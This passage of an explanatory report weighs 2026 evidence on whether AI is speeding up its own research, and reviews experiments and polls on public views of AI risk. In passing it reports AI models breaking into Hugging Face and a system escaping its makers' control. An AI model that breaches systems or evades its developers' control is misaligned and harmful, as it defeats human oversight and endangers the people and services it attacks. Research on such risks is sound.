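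OpenAI's data appear to show by far the largest acceleration. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly each model predicts text it hasn't seen, before reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

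A forum user called gw offered a more mundane explanation the same month in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had struggled for two years to make its pretraining runs bigger, and its president had described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. A company that fixes such a problem can use the ideas and chips it accumulated in the meantime, so its models' loss will fall quickly for a while. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation. Because it relies on public information and doesn't require AI to have sped up the work, the sevenfold figure is poor evidence that AI is improving itself.

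Pretraining loss can also fail to reflect progress at all. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and its later reasoning model o3 had a score of 149, although their pretraining loss was about the same. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

METR's measurements of coding tasks show an acceleration that began in 2024, well before the one at Anthropic. Since then, the length of task that AI can manage has doubled every three to four months, about twice the earlier pace, as Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The most recent measurements come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, who warn in the full title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

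| Whose models | What was measured | Periods compared | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benchmark index (AECI) | Since October 2025, against March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |
| All developers | Benchmark index | The same | 1.4 times as fast |
| Google DeepMind | Its own internal index | Up to October 2026 | No significant change |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss | Since February 2026, against 2022 to early 2026 | About 7 times as fast |
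| Leading models generally | Length of coding tasks | Since 2024, against the trend since 2019 | About twice as fast |

These rows don't contradict one another. Anthropic could have accelerated while Google did not, and OpenAI could have improved its pretraining more than anything else. But combining the 7 from one row with a separate story about coding agents would not show that AI had made AI research seven times faster.

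### Rising costs and the lesson from mathematics

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made the best-known sceptical case in September, before METR published its findings, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). The economics blogger Noah Smith published the essay and condensed its arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). Naam argued from OpenAI's data that AI could automate only short chunks of the research process, and another writer, Theo Jaffee, added that it could not yet fully automate even the smaller tasks. Naam also expected that each improvement in AI's ability would speed up research by less than the one before, and that further acceleration would require exponentially more chips and money. He saw no sign that progress had sped up.

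Later findings have weakened the last of these arguments the most. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who share Naam's doubts about an explosion, found one in AI generally. These findings don't refute the other arguments, because a lab can double its pace while people still do the parts of research that take longest.

According to Smith's summary, Garicano and Imas show that AI has been advancing faster but that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR reported no sign of bottlenecks or diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration over the next year. These findings are compatible because METR was asking how fast a company could go, while Garicano and Imas were asking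 how much it had to pay for that speed. If a lab quadruples its spending and doubles its pace, progress is faster but each unit costs twice as much. Outsiders cannot check how METR dealt with costs, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Rising costs make an intelligence explosion less likely, but the history of computer chips shows they don't rule one out. Spending is also only a rough guide to how quickly ideas are getting harder to find, because much of the money goes to chips and electricity, which would still cost money even if AI did all the researchers' work for free.

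The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases his case for an explosion on AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. In the passages Smith quotes, Patel attributes this to mathematics having answers a computer can check, which lets AI practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research has the same property and also rewards persistence and skill at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, both of which current models have in abundance. Once AI matches the best human researchers, he expects algorithms to improve radically faster.

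The comparison works for many small research tasks, where an agent can try hundreds of variations of a program overnight and measure which ones run faster. It is weaker for the discoveries that matter most, because an idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it there takes a large training run. Checking a proof by computer takes far less computing. Patel doesn't think current models are close to replacing office workers in general. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says he has long argued that their inability to learn on the job makes them less productive. He expects superintelligence by 2030, which is sooner than most people expect but later than Cotra's "within a year," a figure she gets by simply extending the recent acceleration.

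A week after METR's report, Tom Davidson, a co-author of the work on software explosions, updated his views in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He now thinks AI will be able to do all AI research much sooner than he had expected, but he changed his estimate of what happens next only moderately. A lab has to turn better models into more research labour, the labour into more useful research, and the research into still better models. METR's findings convinced him that better models supply much more labour than he had thought. They also rule out the strictest view of bottlenecks, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. But a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow progress later, when labour has grown much further, and he thought the outcome "could go either way".

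### Three claims that a headline can merge

"AI writes most of the code", "progress has accelerated" and "an intelligence explosion has begun" are claims about different quantities. Checking the first requires counting lines of code, and checking the second requires measuring how much models improve in a year and comparing that with earlier years. The third is true only if improvement keeps speeding up because AI is doing the research, even if nobody adds more chips.

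By the end of 2026, AI wrote most of the code at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's figures show that this can happen without faster progress. Anthropic's figures are good evidence of faster progress on well-specified tasks, but they show only one increase in speed. Nobody has yet published evidence that progress keeps getting faster with each generation of models.

In a note on a chart of how much research Anthropic has automated, Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who regards AI as a normal technology, distinguishes handing a task to AI from automating the task, automating a whole process, making faster progress, improving recursively and exploding. He thinks software companies provide a precedent. At many of them, AI writes nearly all the code, yet they still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. On Anthropic's chart, the highest level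 of automation was still at zero. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Extrapolating is reasonable, but it assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which Narayanan doubts. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify in advance.

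The Associated Press opened its story on METR's report by saying that Anthropic was "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year before. A reader could think this meant the company was releasing twice as many models, or finishing each in half the time. Further down, Chan and Huamani gave the narrower finding that models were improving twice as fast at "well specified tasks", and explained how METR is funded. A more accurate opening would have been barely longer: Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, METR estimates, though the company withheld most of the key evidence.

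A reporter who gets the next such figure could ask which companies' models it covers, when the comparison starts and whether it includes unreleased models. The reporter could also ask whether spending on experiments rose, since METR and Tadepalli may differ on that point. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let members see the evidence behind the 80% while keeping it from competitors.

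The choice of measure would matter even more if governments or companies used it to set a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In reply, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but listed drawbacks to using it as a limit. A lab at the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems, or use the wait to invent better training methods. OpenAI could have gone from GPT-4o to o3 without triggering a limit based on loss alone.

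### Is the explosion the right thing to argue about?

Smith had published Naam's essay and followed the replies, but by late November he doubted that this was the right argument to have. Almost every AI safety discussion he encounters in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He suggests that focusing on an explosion may be the wrong way to think about AI safety.

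The events of 2026 give his objection some support. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not improved themselves, and better security would have been just as useful if progress had been slowing down. Davidson, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, estimates that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion, and adds that "we can't handle that". Governments therefore don't need economists to agree about diminishing returns before they prepare for dangerous models. The dispute still matters for deciding how much time there is, because testing centres that take three years to build would suit steady progress but come too late for an explosion in 2027.

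Dan Williams, a philosopher who leans towards scepticism, describes a "superintelligence perspective" made up of three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and these systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Each prediction combines a direction with a speed and a scale. In his account, responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and don't dismiss it as fancy autocomplete, but they doubt the predicted speed and scale. One of their reasons is that predicting the largest and fastest change in human history requires unusually strong evidence.

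Williams is sympathetic to these doubts but doesn't think any of them is decisive. He argues that even the strongest don't cast doubt on the direction of change, and that a society expecting slow, uneven and partial self-improvement still has a great deal to prepare for. He also thinks the believers' forecasts have often been better than their critics'. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025.

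Forecasters may have been too cautious about research speed as well. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that the pace of AI progress would triple by 2029. By October 2026, with more than two years to go, METR would not have been surprised to learn that Anthropic was already moving three times as fast as before. This doesn't prove the forecasters wrong, because they were judging progress across the whole field and by a different measure.

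## Experiments on what these stories do to public opinion

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Experiments can separate the effect of the stories from the effect of AI itself, which polls can't do. The few that researchers have run suggest that frightening headlines make people slightly more worried about catastrophe but don't reliably make them less worried about other things.

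### Testing the distraction hypothesis

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics of the 2023 open letters had claimed. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

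The participants then rated statements about what AI might do. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read the existential headlines and people who read none. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study 1, February 2024 (3,000 in the US) | Study 2, May 2024 (1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK) | Study 3, June 2024 (4,800 in the US) |
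|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without it, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if all of them were false.

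The only result that looks like distraction is in Study 2. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact if they happened, by 0.42 points out of ten. After the correction, this difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051). But the same people also rated immediate harms as more likely, the opposite of what the critics would expect. Study 3 repeated both questions with more people and found no significant effect on either. Based on its published figures, the true effect on perceived impact was probably between −0.2 and +0.4, a range that excludes a drop as large as the one in Study 2.

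The paper's title is firmer than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. That is a fair summary for individual readers. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. (They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if one of them is the end of humanity. Some people may have been rating how seriously they took each idea.)

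However, O'Shaughnessy's worry in 2023 was about a Senate hearing, where time is limited. Survey participants can rate every danger as serious, but a committee that spends its morning on superintelligence has less time for other subjects. The experiments therefore leave open whether warnings of extinction crowd other subjects out of hearings, budgets or newspapers.

### Does it matter how soon?

Stories about the singularity often include a predicted date. Anil Menon of UC Merced and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested whether the date affects public opinion. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group was given no timeline.

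UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 version significantly raised worry about job loss. If a closer date frightened people more, the 2026 group should have been the most worried. Menon and Zhang suggest that the distant date may have seemed more credible. The result could also be due to chance. With about 600 people in each group, one version can reach statistical significance and another miss it even if their real effects are the same.

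The combined result for the three timelines is more dependable. Reading any of them modestly increased concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern. A caption in the university's press release still said that workers were "slightly more worried by a shorter AI-takeover timeline", although the study was about jobs, not a takeover.

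A text can change opinion about policy if it proposes one. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a short, made-up political statement. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. It raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group. An optimistic version lowered it by 2.6 points.

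The two experiments are compatible. Menon and Zhang gave people a forecast and left them to work out what should follow, while in Battiston and colleagues' experiment a politician told them what should follow. Battiston and colleagues also had a larger sample, which could detect smaller effects. *AI 2027* was closer to Menon and Zhang's forecast, since it ended in two possible futures and had no list of demands. Its successor includes a plan for a verified slowdown, which makes it closer to the politician's message.

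### Getting people to act

Battiston and colleagues also offered people a choice of real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, and about 3% did. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign, even though the balanced one had increased demand for intervention by four points. People who are told a problem has two sides may want politicians to deal with it but feel less sure which petition to support.

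Campaigners want to know which warnings get people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They did the study for the Seismic Foundation, a group that wants the public to press for rules on AI. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least.

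Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although 18-to-24-year-olds put them fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low ranking: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay little attention to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They think *AI 2027* is weakened by readers' poor feel for exponential growth, which will make the plot seem unrealistic to them. All of this is plausible, but the test only ranked the messages and could not show why people chose them.

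A forced choice also shows only that people found the other messages more compelling, not that the losing message has no effect. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could shift the average. A single odd line about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a better sentence about extinction might have scored higher.

Trippenbach and colleagues take existential risk seriously, but they recommend talking about jobs and children because they think public anger about those will produce laws that also reduce existential risk. This is roughly the reverse of the distraction hypothesis, since concern about present harms would build support for measures against future ones.

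### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

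*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70% among the 89 people who answered both times. People chose among seven ranges, and the middle ones were 20 points wide, so the median only had to move from one range to the next to rise that much. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range as before.

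Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate after the talk and none a lower one, and their average rose by 12 points. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the talk, when hearing many new arguments might have made people remember knowing less than they did.

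The audience was self-selected, which limits how far the results apply to other people. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are unusual, and these attendees already put the risk at 50% before it began. AI researchers gave a median of 5% in 2023 in response to a similar question that left out the assumption about companies. Only about half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys, and those who found the talk annoying may have been less likely to complete the second. There was no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper. The polling was anonymous, and he and Kestin acknowledge most of these problems, but an outside researcher would have been a better judge of how persuasive he was.

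The Harvard audience as a whole moved about as much as Hoes and Gilardi's headline readers. The headline readers' rise of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 7% of the scale, and the average rise at Harvard was about six points out of 100. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but the newcomers' 12-point rise stands out.

An hour of argument gives people reasons to believe a claim and answers their first objections, while a headline mostly repeats the claim. People who already know the arguments gain little from hearing them again. By 2024, most participants in the online experiments, including the control group, who read nothing, had probably come across the idea that AI might destroy humanity. Hoes and Gilardi therefore measured the effect of five more headlines on people already familiar with the idea. The cumulative effect of these stories since the first Terminator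 film could be much larger, but no experiment can now remove that earlier exposure.

The newcomers at Harvard had also chosen to attend the discussion, and they gave their second answer right after it, so nobody knows how many would have given the same answer a month later.

The online experiments are also getting old. When Hoes and Gilardi ran theirs, an AI system that escaped its makers' control was a hypothetical danger. After the break-in at Hugging Face, a headline about such a system could report a recent event, so headlines would be harder to sort into existential and immediate risks. Menon and Zhang's nearest date has arrived, and 2030 may now seem as believable as 2060 did when they ran their experiment. Researchers would have to repeat the experiments to find out whether warnings have a larger effect in 2026 because people find them more credible, or a smaller one because nearly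 everybody has heard them.

### What Americans told pollsters in the autumn of 2026

Three American polls from September 2026 asked about the speed of AI, the risk of losing control of it, or superintelligence itself. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports the results of the AP-NORC poll, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, give more of the answers. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a survey by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. The third poll is in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

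| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing "too fast", "too slow" or "about right"? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |
| AP-NORC | How important is it for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Bryson Gillette, 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligent AI, meaning AI smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |
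| Bryson Gillette | How much control would humans keep over it? | 61% little or none |
| CBS News | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | Most worried that they would |

These answers don't all express the same fear. People can say that AI is developing "too fast" because they dislike data centres or expect to lose their jobs, even if they have never heard of superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's question is more specific because it included a definition. Pollsters will need definitions even more now that the White House has begun to call every kind of AI "Super Intelligence". The CBS poll found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, which is close to what the labs' employees had asked for in July.

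The public had different priorities from the politicians at the 2025 House hearing, who had talked mostly about China. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults thought competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy, well below the share who wanted to keep AI under human control or protect workers. Majorities in both parties said AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

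The surveys give little basis for predicting that these worries would influence the November midterm elections, as Mousicos's headline suggested they might. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither, so a voter who wanted to stop superintelligence would have had trouble choosing a party.

It is also unclear how much people care about the issue compared with others. When the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Around 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, so the worry was common, but few people put it first. The hacks and petitions of 2026 may have changed the ranking, but the AP-NORC poll can't show whether they did because it asked only about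 priorities within AI policy.

Job loss is the more familiar worry. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that it was the top fear among 51,993 Americans in a survey Anthropic commissioned in late 2025. Berkowitz's *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (2026) describes a survey of more than 7,300 adults the following October, which scored feelings about AI at 42 out of 100, with lower scores more negative. Respondents expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs, which is closer to Citrini's story than to Good's.

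A Swedish survey suggests that many people hold the ideas behind the singularity loosely. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports answers collected from 1,026 people between June and October 2024. While 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to machines able to do every type of job as well as humans, 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, even though human-level AI comes first in most versions of the story. Some respondents may have reasoned, sensibly, that a machine could escape human control without being able to do every job. Others probably recognised the idea of uncontrollable machines from films and had never thought about whether AI could do every job.

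### The public, lab staff and forecasters

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff similar questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

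The second gap partly reflects differences between jobs. AI is better at programming than at nursing, so a programmer and a nurse could agree about AI and still give very different answers. The question about discoveries doesn't have this problem. Staff at Anthropic know more about unreleased models than the public does, but they also chose to work there, and many will get richer if the optimistic forecasts come true.

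In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the groups seem to disagree much more about how capable AI will become than about what more capable AI would do to jobs.

Outside forecasters' answers fall between those of the two groups on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The figures below come from its April and May 2026 survey, reported in Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

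| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours? | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| How long a task will it manage at that success rate by the end of 2026? | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Will AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years be positive? | 42% yes | 57.5% yes | 69.8% yes |
| Change since summer 2025 in AI's expected importance by 2040, on a ten-level scale | +0.07 | +0.20 | +0.39 |

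The second forecast was nearly out of date before the survey closed. On 8 May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of three hours and six minutes, with more than seven months of the year left.

The last row is some of the best evidence on how the viral stories of early 2026 affected opinion. Moltbook, Shumer's essay and Citrini's memo all became national news between the panel's two surveys, but the members of the public on the panel barely changed their minds about how important AI would be. The specialists, who were probably following the models as well as the headlines, changed theirs more. Both surveys came before the companies' summer warnings, and opinion could have moved afterwards.

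The experts forecast AGI much later than any of the lab leaders did. Assuming it comes this century, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. But the experts gave only an 80% chance that it would come this century, which moves their even-odds date to the late 2050s.

The panel's forecast can be reconciled with that of Anthropic's staff because the two surveys asked about very different achievements. For the panel, AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human, while Anthropic asked about a single discovery. A person could therefore expect AI to win a Nobel Prize in 2029 and still be unable to replace a good lawyer in 2045.

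In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described a "night and day" gap between a wary public and optimistic AI experts. In the panel, too, the public is less hopeful than the experts about where AI progress will lead. It also expects slower progress than they do, so its wariness can't come simply from believing that a singularity is near.

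### What officials believe

Researchers know less about policymakers' beliefs than about other people's, though policymakers' beliefs matter most for policy. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials from American counties, towns and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. Most expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation over the following decades. They felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI and did not expect to have to make any soon.

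Support for regulating AI rose significantly between the two surveys. It rose most among Republicans, a majority of whom favoured regulation in the second survey. Hatz and colleagues can't say which of the events between the surveys caused the rise. The 2023 survey ran from 9 May to 20 June, and the extinction statement was published on 30 May. Comparing officials who answered before that day with those who answered after it would be a rough test of whether the statement changed their views, although about 500 people may be too few to detect a small effect.

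Town councillors' views in 2023 are a poor guide to those of senators or European commissioners in 2026. Members of Congress talk about superintelligence in hearings, but they are speaking to voters, donors and colleagues, and Vance may tell the president something different from what he told a columnist. Surveying legislators and their advisers anonymously every year, with the same questions, would show whether their timelines had shortened. In an experiment, researchers could also brief half of a group of congressional aides on self-improving AI and the other half on hacking, then ask both groups a month later which measures they would recommend.

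None of these experiments on the public isolated the central claim of the singularity story, that AI will improve itself faster and faster, to test whether it adds to people's fear or to their support for slowing AI down. Hoes and Gilardi tested warnings of catastrophe, and the other researchers tested forecasts about jobs or general arguments about danger.
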